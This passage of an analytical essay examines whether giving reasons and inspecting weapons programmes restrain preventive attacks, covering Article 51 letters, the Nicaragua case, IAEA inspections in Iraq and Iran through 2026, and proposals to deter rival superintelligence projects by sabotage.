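Israel's ambassador, Danon (2025), forwarded Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's explanation of the attack on Iran in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar called the threat from Iran's weapons programmes "existential and imminent" and the attack the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The second argument is about losing the chance to act and does not depend on an Iranian attack being about to start. Sa'ar did not mention Article 51.

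Dorothy Shea, then the senior American diplomat at the UN, did cite it when she reported the American strikes in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). Her letter was informative by the standards of Green's sample. She named the three nuclear sites, said the strikes aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and listed earlier Iranian attacks on American forces and on Israel. She called the strikes "necessary and proportionate" but did not argue why, or identify a particular attack that they were meant to prevent.

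In January 2026 American forces struck Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, told the UN Security Council that this was "a law enforcement operation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Does Not Want to Occupy Venezuela, US Tells UN Meeting* (2026). The United States also cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, according to Reuters' *Legality of US capture of Venezuela's Maduro in focus at United Nations*. But it sent no Article 51 report, according to *Report 20260105A* (2026) in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's database of presidential reports to Congress on the use of force. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the Council's response as muted.

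The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz, writing for the United States, described the campaign as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". He argued that any judgement of how imminent the threat was had to consider decades of Iranian misconduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Israel also wrote on 10 March, and Meletis (2026), in *The attack on Iran at the UN*, quotes its claim that Iran's capabilities would "soon" have passed the point at which Israel could defend itself.

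*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, written for Just Security by a former drafter of such letters, disputes the legal arguments in the American one. It argues that the fighting of June 2025 had ended in a ceasefire, so the February attack was a new use of force that needed its own justification. It adds that Waltz had not said which Iranian attack on Israel gave the United States a right to help defend it, and that any right to respond to the hostage crisis of 1979 had expired long ago. The article also cites reports that the attackers chose the timing because they had an opportunity to strike Iran's Supreme Leader. If those reports are correct, the letter did not give the reason for the timing.

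On 19 February, nine days before the bombing began, Iran wrote that the American build-up carried "a real risk of military aggression" and asked the Council to act "without delay", according to The National (2026). Iran then claimed self-defence for its response to the bombing and struck targets in neighbouring Gulf states.

Britain sent a letter about its own defensive measures on 7 March, and Iran replied that Britain's reasons were "unfounded and unjustifiable", according to Eghtesad Online (2026). The Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in a resolution with 136 co-sponsors. The attacks continued, and Qatar complained about them in its ninth letter, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Governments questioned and answered one another, much as jawboning requires, but there is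 little sign that the exchange itself changed what any of them did.

### Proposals for reform

Several Latin American governments have tried to get more use out of the reports. Mexico's representative complained in 2018 that he did not know whether the Council was more than a "filing office" for them. Mexico held an informal meeting in February 2021, at which 33 other states spoke. Mexico's ambassador, de la Fuente (2021), warned in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* that the reports must not become "blank cheques" for using force. Participants also complained that the reports were hard to find.

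Brazil has proposed a page on the Council's website listing every Article 51 letter, and wants governments to give enough information for others to judge whether their use of force was necessary and proportionate. Security Council Report suggests that the Council's working group on procedure write guidelines on what a report should contain, when it is due and how the Council should respond. It also suggests encouraging reporting states to brief the Council in public. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues in Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* that the Council should at least remind states of their duty to report.

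A public briefing would come closest to the managerial model, because a government would have to face questions while its reasons were fresh. UN officials could build a database without asking the Council to judge any state. Guidelines would be harder, since the Council would have to adopt them by consensus, and some of its members use force themselves. Sievers and Daws doubt that the Council could unite to start reviewing letters after so many decades. In 1986 a UN working group discussed a bolder idea, letting the Secretary-General investigate when a state failed to report, but nothing came of it.

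Security Council Report also suggests asking the International Court for an advisory opinion on the scope of Article 51, which the General Assembly could request without facing a veto. An opinion might settle some honest disagreements, but it would not bind anyone, and governments seldom attack because they have misread the Charter. All these reforms would improve the explanation a government gives after an attack, but none would require one beforehand, when questions might still change its mind.

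### Nicaragua v. United States

A court can at least issue a binding ruling, and Abram Chayes helped Nicaragua seek one against his own country, the United States. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice that April, and Chayes joined its legal team.

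Nicaragua could sue because the United States had declared in 1946 that it would accept the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with states that had made the same commitment. Three days before the suit, the Reagan administration announced that the declaration no longer covered Central America, although the declaration required six months' notice of termination. In May 1984 the Court ordered the United States to stop mining or blocking Nicaragua's ports, and in November it ruled that it could hear the case. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985. That October it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which it has never restored.

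The Court continued the case after the United States withdrew. Before withdrawing, the United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbours from rebels whom Nicaragua supplied. A condition in the American declaration prevented the Court from applying the Charter, so it relied on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. On 27 June 1986, the Court rejected the claim of self-defence by twelve votes to three. It ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and ordered the United States to stop and pay compensation.

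The judges also noted that the United States had not reported its supposed self-defence to the Security Council. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented, pointing out that a state cannot keep an operation secret and also report it publicly. He thought it would be "bizarre" if aggressors could act covertly but their victims could not. Schwebel identified a real drawback of transparency, but a government that keeps its operation secret also prevents other states from checking whether it is the victim or the aggressor.

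The United States did not obey the judgment. Two days before the ruling, the House of Representatives had approved 100 million dollars in aid for the Contras, and the money became available that autumn. Only the Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The General Assembly then called on it to comply by 94 votes to 3, but the United States never paid compensation. Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out in 1990, and the next government, which wanted good relations and American aid, dropped the case in 1991.

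The Court probably had little to do with the changes in American policy towards Nicaragua during these years. The mining had stopped, amid anger in Congress, by the time the judges ordered an end to it. The Senate had condemned it by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua sued. Congress cut off military aid to the Contras later in 1984, restored it in 1986 and refused more in 1988, after a scandal over secret funding. Legislators restrained the president more than the judges did. American courts did not take up the judgment either, though Koh's theory of internalisation would require it. American citizens living in Nicaragua asked a US court to stop the aid and lost.

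The judgment's clearest possible effect is on reporting, but the United States seems to have been willing all along to report operations that it was willing to admit. It reported a clash with Libya in March 1986, three months before the judgment, and sent the Council five letters about clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf between September 1987 and July 1988.

### Do reasons work slowly, through other states?

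A defender of the managerial model could reply that a reporting letter or a court judgment can't be expected to stop a war by itself. On this view, a duty to give reasons works slowly and mostly by influencing third parties, such as allies deciding whether to lend their bases and judges who may later hold a government to what it wrote.

The Court did eventually use the letters on the Persian Gulf to assess an American claim of self-defence. Iran sued the United States over attacks on its oil platforms, under a 1955 treaty between the two countries that still gave the Court jurisdiction. This time the United States argued the case to the end. The judges quoted its Article 51 letters of October 1987 and April 1988 to establish what it had claimed. In 2003, about fifteen years after the attacks, they decided that the attacks did not qualify as self-defence. They ordered no compensation because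 they found that the attacks had not violated the treaty's protection of trade.

Allies responded much faster in 2026. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States because they considered the attack on Iran illegal, according to the Just Security article on the American letter. Other European leaders refused to join the war. This is better evidence for the managerial reply, although these governments also had practical reasons to stay out. The restrictions hindered the campaign but did not stop it, and Downs would call them a penalty. The American letter arrived ten days into the war, so it can hardly have prompted the first restrictions, which came from allies applying the rule against force on their own judgment.

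Giving reasons can also weaken the rule. Under the law of treaties, what states do and accept can affect how lawyers read a treaty, so a broad claim of self-defence that no state contests may widen the right. Lewis and colleagues argue that silence alone should not normally count as acceptance, and most of the states at Mexico's meeting agreed. Governments may still copy an argument that others have used without penalty. When Turkey cited Article 51 for an operation in Syria in 2018, the Syrian government blamed the Security Council for letting an American-led coalition use the same article for years.

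## Does inspecting a rival's weapons programme prevent an attack on it?

A government that bombs another country's weapons programme usually accuses that country of breaking a treaty. The target may have broken a promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the attacker may have broken Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force against other states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages the target's compliance by counting its nuclear material, inspecting its plants, asking about discrepancies and reporting to a board of 35 governments. No body manages the attacker's compliance, for example by inspecting its air bases or asking about its military plans.

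The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards. Safeguards could make an attack less likely by reassuring a rival. They could also make one more likely by giving the rival proof of a breach or help in choosing targets. Or they could make no difference, because inspectors report what a state has done with its nuclear material, while a preventive strike responds to what the state might do later.

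Even perfect inspection can only give a warning, which has to arrive in time. Let *C* be the time a state needs to turn diverted material into a weapon, *D* the longest time a diversion could go unnoticed, and *R* the time other governments need to respond. Inspection gives a rival useful warning only if

*D* + *R* < *C*

More frequent inspections shorten the time it takes to detect a violation (*D*), and limits on a state's nuclear material lengthen the time it needs to build a weapon (*C*). Neither affects how long other governments take to respond (*R*), and a rival that doubts they will ever act may treat *R* as endless.

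### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under safeguards. Israel had not joined the treaty.

Five days later the Israeli ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that diplomacy had failed and that the raid was "an elementary act of self-preservation". On 19 June he explained why inspection had not reassured his government. He complained that Iraq could reject individual inspectors, that they would come no more than three or four times a year, usually with notice, and that they could look only at what Iraq had declared (UN Security Council, *2288th Meeting*, 1981). In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had kept inspectors out altogether. With three visits a year, *D* could be four months. Blum also quoted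 a warning from a newspaper article that a state might divert material only days before putting it into a bomb. That would make *C* very short.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the same meeting that inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's fuel in January. Iraq could produce plutonium in quantity only by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector would easily see. Israel claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres below the reactor, and later corrected the depth to four metres. Eklund replied that the inspectors knew the room well and that it held machinery for the control rods. Israel had acted in spite of the IAEA's findings, and Eklund concluded that the agency's safeguards system had "also been attacked".

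All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. They called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq had also asked for mandatory sanctions, but the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government would not approve anything "unfairly punitive".

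Inspection might well have worked at Osirak. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, notes that French technicians were always at the reactor and filed daily reports, so a diversion would probably not have stayed hidden for four months. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce one kilogram of plutonium a year, while Israel estimated eight. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident that inspectors would have caught Iraq.

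None of this seems to have reduced Israel's fear. According to Reiter, Israeli agents caused an explosion in April 1979 that damaged the reactor cores while they were still in France. IAEA inspectors first visited the construction site that September, so Israel had begun its campaign before they had anything to report. Israel was worried about Saddam Hussein, who in 1975 had called the purchase of the reactors "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Inspectors could not determine his intentions by counting his fuel.

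There is also little sign that the IAEA helped Israel find its target. Israel's confusion about the room under the reactor suggests that it was not working from the agency's information. Inspection did give Israel a justification for the attack, though an unusual one, because Blum cited the weaknesses of the inspection system rather than anything inspectors had found.

### What the raid did to Iraq's programme

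Inspecting Iraq became harder immediately after the raid. IAEA inspectors reached Baghdad within days but could not approach the damaged fuel store because of suspected unexploded bombs. Iraq offered to let them in if they signed a waiver of its liability, but they could not sign one.

The destruction of Osirak did more damage in the longer term. According to Reiter, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar persuaded Hussein not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors kept visiting the declared sites while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

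Researchers disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that it set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. She judges that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Reiter dates the decision to build one to before the raid, when Hussein gave an order in December 1979. His source for that order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability several colleagues and inspectors have questioned. Jeremy Tamsett argues that the raid caused a critical delay by cutting off the plutonium route, but Reiter replies that the inspectors would have blocked that route anyway.

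The secret programme also confirmed one of Blum's complaints. Safeguards seem to have worked at the sites Iraq declared, but for a decade inspectors missed the work it did elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

Other governments tried a few times to manage Israel's behaviour as well as Iraq's. Ireland's representative told the UN Security Council that he found it "deeply worrying" that Israel claimed a right to act similarly in future. In *Resolution 40/6*, adopted in 1985, the UN General Assembly complained that Israel had not yet promised not to attack nuclear facilities, and asked the IAEA to consider ways of obtaining such a promise. The agency could not have enforced one, and in 2007 Israel bombed the site in Syria. By then criticism of the Osirak raid had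 faded. Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, thinks the raid gradually became "respectable", which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks.

### Disarming Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had far greater powers. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, oversaw the rest. Iraq could not export oil freely until it had satisfied them. The extent of the hidden nuclear programme surprised the inspectors, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

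Much of the inspectors' daily work resembled the managerial process. They compared Iraq's declarations with its records, interviewed its scientists and asked about the gaps. But Iraq was answering under economic sanctions and the threat of bombing. It still concealed a great deal, and it did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. By 1998 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled.

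Intelligence agencies used the inspections too. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In December 1998, after the Special Commission reported that Iraq was obstructing it, the inspectors left and American and British forces bombed the country for four days. They hit the headquarters of security services that the inspectors had been investigating on suspicion of hiding weapons. No other case provides better evidence that inspection can help an attacker choose targets. The case also gave some support to Iraq's complaints about spying, which Iraq had often used as an excuse for obstruction. Iraq kept the weapons inspectors out for almost four years, and foreign governments lost their best source of information about the country.

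Saddam Hussein let weapons inspectors return to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade and the Security Council had unanimously given him a "final opportunity" to comply. The inspectors carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months, found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, asked for a few more months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

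Favourable inspection reports could do little to reduce Washington's fear of Iraqi weapons, because that fear did not depend on the reports. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said that the return of inspectors would give no assurance that Iraq was complying and might provide "false comfort". On that view, Iraq was guilty even if inspectors found no weapons, because it must have hidden them well. Washington agreed to try inspections first, largely because its allies wanted them, so the inspections may have delayed the war by some months.

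There is considerable evidence that inspection supplied a justification for attacking Iraq. The minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002 record Prime Minister Tony Blair saying that it would make a big difference, politically and legally, if Hussein refused to admit the inspectors. In January 2003 President George W. Bush listed quantities of anthrax and nerve agent for which Iraq had never accounted to the UN. Many of those figures came from the work of earlier inspectors, who had recorded gaps between what Iraq might have made and what it could prove it had destroyed. Under the managerial model, such gaps are matters for further discussion, but Bush presented them as evidence of hidden weapons.

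American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. Inspection, sanctions and the threat of force had therefore disarmed Iraq before the invasion, which was meant to do so. In a later article about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer judges that between 1991 and 2003 air strikes on Iraq were largely ineffectual, that containment "crumbled" and that regime change was disastrous. Support for the sanctions had weakened by the end, but the containment policy was still in place after the weapons were gone.

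Hussein later told American interrogators that he had not been more open about Iraq's weapons because he feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Transparency that reassures one rival can reveal a state's weakness to another. The managerial model largely leaves out this risk because it is based on the premise that more information benefits everyone.

The war also affected the rule against force. In a September 2003 speech quoted by Joyner, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the argument for attacking states while they were still developing weapons a "fundamental challenge" to the principles on which peace had rested since 1945. While Blix's teams were inspecting Iraqi factories the previous winter, no UN body was examining whether the United States intended to attack.

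### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2002 opponents of its government revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran reached an agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for fifteen years, and to enrich it to at most 3.67 per cent, whereas weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, and the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

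The agreement shortened *D* and lengthened *C*. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb before the agreement, and about a year under it. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal required the parties to discuss a dispute before sanctions could return. A government that thought another was failing to comply could complain to a joint commission of the parties, which had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had five more to consider the board's non-binding opinion. If the complainant was still dissatisfied, it could stop meeting its own commitments and notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member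 could veto that vote, so a single Western permanent member could bring the sanctions back and Russia could not block their return.

The 2015 nuclear deal worked reasonably well as a check on Iran, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. But the deal did little to stop the United States from changing its mind. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from it and restored American sanctions without going through its dispute procedure. He objected mainly to the deal's terms, including its expiry dates and lack of limits on missiles, and more inspection could not have resolved those objections.

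Iran kept within the main limits for another year and then exceeded them in stages. Britain, France and Germany invoked the procedure in January 2020, but it settled nothing, because Iran wanted relief from American sanctions that the Europeans could not lift. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In July 2024 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran could produce the material for one bomb in one or two weeks. At that speed, even prompt detection would leave very little time for diplomacy.

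The years of the agreement are the best evidence that inspection can reduce the risk of attack. Israel had openly discussed bombing Iran around 2012. The best-known sabotage at Natanz also happened either before the agreement, as with the Stuxnet computer attack, or after the American withdrawal ended the period when all the parties were observing it, as with the explosions in 2020 and 2021. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed the agreement throughout. It may have restrained him more by making an attack harder to justify to Washington than by calming his fears.

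### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit this plant, at Isfahan, on the day Israel attacked.

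Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry accused Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, of making his agency a partner in the war.

Netanyahu's account suggests that the board's finding did not cause the attack, despite the timing. He said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned the attack for April. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend abroad. But the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said after the attack that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

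Inspection probably increased Israeli fears in one respect, because it showed exactly how large the danger was. The IAEA reported that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The inspectors' findings were accurate and alarming, and the confidence in transparency behind the managerial model tends to obscure that possibility.

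Iran suspects that information from the IAEA has reached its enemies. This is plausible after what happened in Iraq, but there is no good public evidence that the agency gave targets to Israel or the United States. Iran's main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, had been public knowledge for years, and Western intelligence had found Fordow before inspectors did. Still, Iran can see that the attackers destroyed or badly damaged the plants it had opened to inspection, while the IAEA does not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan.

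### Inspection after the bombing

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed with the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, on a way to resume inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the sanctions took effect later that month. Iran then said the September agreement no longer applied.

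The United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and mainly hit command centres, air defences and missile sites, although nuclear facilities were also hit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran reached a memorandum that called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and for the United States to waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Raufoglu, in *US Keeps Military Option Alive As Iran Talks Near A Critical Test*, describes a 60-day arrangement that stopped open hostilities but left the core disputes unresolved.

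ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that in early December talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was no trust because the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table".

Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had gone a year and a half without "continuity of knowledge" of the stock, meaning an unbroken record of where the material was. Once that record breaks, inspectors have to establish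 what happened to the material in the meantime, as well as count what is there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan.

Iran has replied with a managerial excuse, saying that it is committed to full safeguards but cannot apply them under present conditions. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes the government calling normal inspections during a war "materially impracticable". The four Western governments answered that no technical obstacle remained. Iran's envoy said that blaming his country for the break in monitoring would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The excuse has some substance, because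 bombed buildings can be unsafe to enter. But Iran has also declined to say where its uranium is, which it could do without anyone entering a bombed building.

Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). He has no comparable legal means of pressing the governments whose threats Iran gives as its reason for refusing. In November Trump was considering new strikes, and inspectors' lack of access was one of the sticking points in the talks, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Washington was thus threatening force partly because of a refusal that Iran blames on such threats.

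The Security Council has shown the same imbalance. When it condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in March 2026, Russia and China abstained because the text ignored the earlier American and Israeli strikes, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained*. The United States joined in condemning Israel in 1981, but in 2026 it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution condemning the strikes.

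Nobody outside Iran can yet say whether the bombing prevented a weapon. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer predicted that an attack would be most counterproductive against a country that had mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb. She gave Iran as the example and expected an attack to strengthen the case for a weapon. She also warned that air strikes can create a false sense of security by driving a programme out of sight. There is no public evidence yet to test her prediction, but her warning describes the IAEA's present difficulty quite closely.

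### Threats and promises

These cases exaggerate how often inspection fails, because all of them ended in an attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare. Most countries under safeguards have never faced one, but most have also never alarmed a rival. North Korea is a more useful comparison. The United States considered bombing its reactor complex in 1994 but made a deal that kept inspectors there. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, and still nobody attacked. Its ability to devastate South Korea probably protected it better than inspection had.

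Advocates of pressure conclude that inspection must be backed by a threat. Events in Iraq partly support this view, since Hussein readmitted inspectors only when an invasion force was gathering. Vice President JD Vance took the same approach to Iran in 2026, signalling during the talks that the United States would use force if they failed. Others conclude that force destroys the cooperation on which inspection depends. This view fits what happened in Iraq after 1981 and again after December 1998, and in Iran since June 2025.

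The two conclusions are compatible if a threat works differently from an attack. Suppose a government that admits inspectors faces a probability *q* of attack, and one that refuses faces a higher probability *r*. Let *A* be the loss an attack would bring and *E* the cost of being inspected, including any secrets that reach an enemy. The threat gives the government a reason to cooperate only if

(*r* − *q*) × *A* > *E*

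In an invented example, *A* is 100 and *E* is 20. If cooperating cuts the chance of an attack from 60 to 10 per cent, it reduces the expected loss from attack by 50, which is more than *E*, so the government does better to cooperate. If cooperating cuts the chance only to 50 per cent, the reduction is 10, and the government does better to refuse. A larger bombing campaign does not encourage cooperation if it is likely to come either way. Using inspectors as spies makes cooperation less worthwhile by raising *E*.

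By this reasoning, the 2003 invasion of Iraq also damaged inspections elsewhere, because it showed other governments that cooperation might not save them. Libya gave up its nuclear programme later that year and opened it to the IAEA, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Khamenei said publicly that Gaddafi had been foolish to disarm. Araghchi now argues similarly about talks, saying the Americans have betrayed every negotiation midway, either by starting a war or by breaking what they had agreed. US officials would answer that Iran had years to account for its nuclear material. Even so, threats cannot persuade a government to accept inspections if it expects to be attacked anyway.

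A promise not to attack could lower *q*. In an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and each January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of where those installations are. They have continued through several military crises, even though the lists could be used to choose targets. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation may do more than the agreement to prevent an attack.

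## What could the model say about a strike on a rival's AI programme?

India and Pakistan can exchange lists of nuclear installations because they agree on what a nuclear installation is. No two governments exchange lists of the data centres where companies train advanced AI, and some strategists expect those data centres to become targets. An attack on one would be a harder case for the managerial model than the nuclear strikes, because the state attacked might not have broken any promise.

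In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how such an attack could come about. They think a country close to building superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would frighten its rivals whether or not the project went well. If the builder lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it might develop weapons that cancelled out other countries' nuclear deterrents. A rival that expected either outcome would have a reason to disable the project early.

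They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Its escalation ladder runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary", but they want every power to know that its rivals are ready to disable a threatening project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls a similar arrangement the "Threat of Sabotage" and suggests that it may arise by default.

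### Sabotage as enforcement

MAIM is a form of enforcement, but it works mainly by destroying the prize, whereas a sanction makes the winner pay for it. No sanction is likely to outweigh the gain from dominating the world. Let *G* be the value of a finished project to the country building it, *c* the cost of trying, and *s* the probability that a rival disables the project in time. The country has no reason to try when

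(1 − *s*) × *G* ≤ *c*

With invented figures of 1,000 for *G* and 100 for *c*, the rival's sabotage has to succeed at least nine times in ten to deter the attempt. If it would miss one project in five, the attempt is still worth making. The larger the prize, the more reliable the sabotage must be.

That is why critics have concentrated on what rivals can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the chips inside are doing or how good the algorithms are. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

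Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One difference is the threshold for acting. A nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event, whereas AI systems improve by degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country should expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The most fearful government would thus set the limit, and the country building the system could not look it up, since there would be no treaty text to interpret.

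Secrecy makes escalation harder to control. Deterrence requires a rival to know that sabotage is likely, but a government that sabotages a project covertly wants to hide its role. Training runs also fail by accident, so a country might mistake its own software bug for sabotage and retaliate against a rival. If several countries are involved, it might also blame the wrong one.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right precautions could turn this impulse into a stable deterrent. They are probably right that the temptation would exist even if nobody endorsed it. But a government's temptation to attack doesn't show that its threats would restrain anyone, and the deterrent's stability would depend on how well the precautions work.

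Several of those precautions are managerial. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain which acts they would treat as more serious, and to use inspections to distinguish ordinary consumer services from threatening projects. But they expect countries to admit inspectors because of the threat of sabotage, and they think a moratorium would be "toothless" without verification. As in the nuclear cases, the threat would encourage cooperation only if cooperating made an attack less likely.

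### What have governments agreed?

The United States and China reached their main agreement on AI in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

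*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements, which promise an exchange of views and a channel but set no limit on what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

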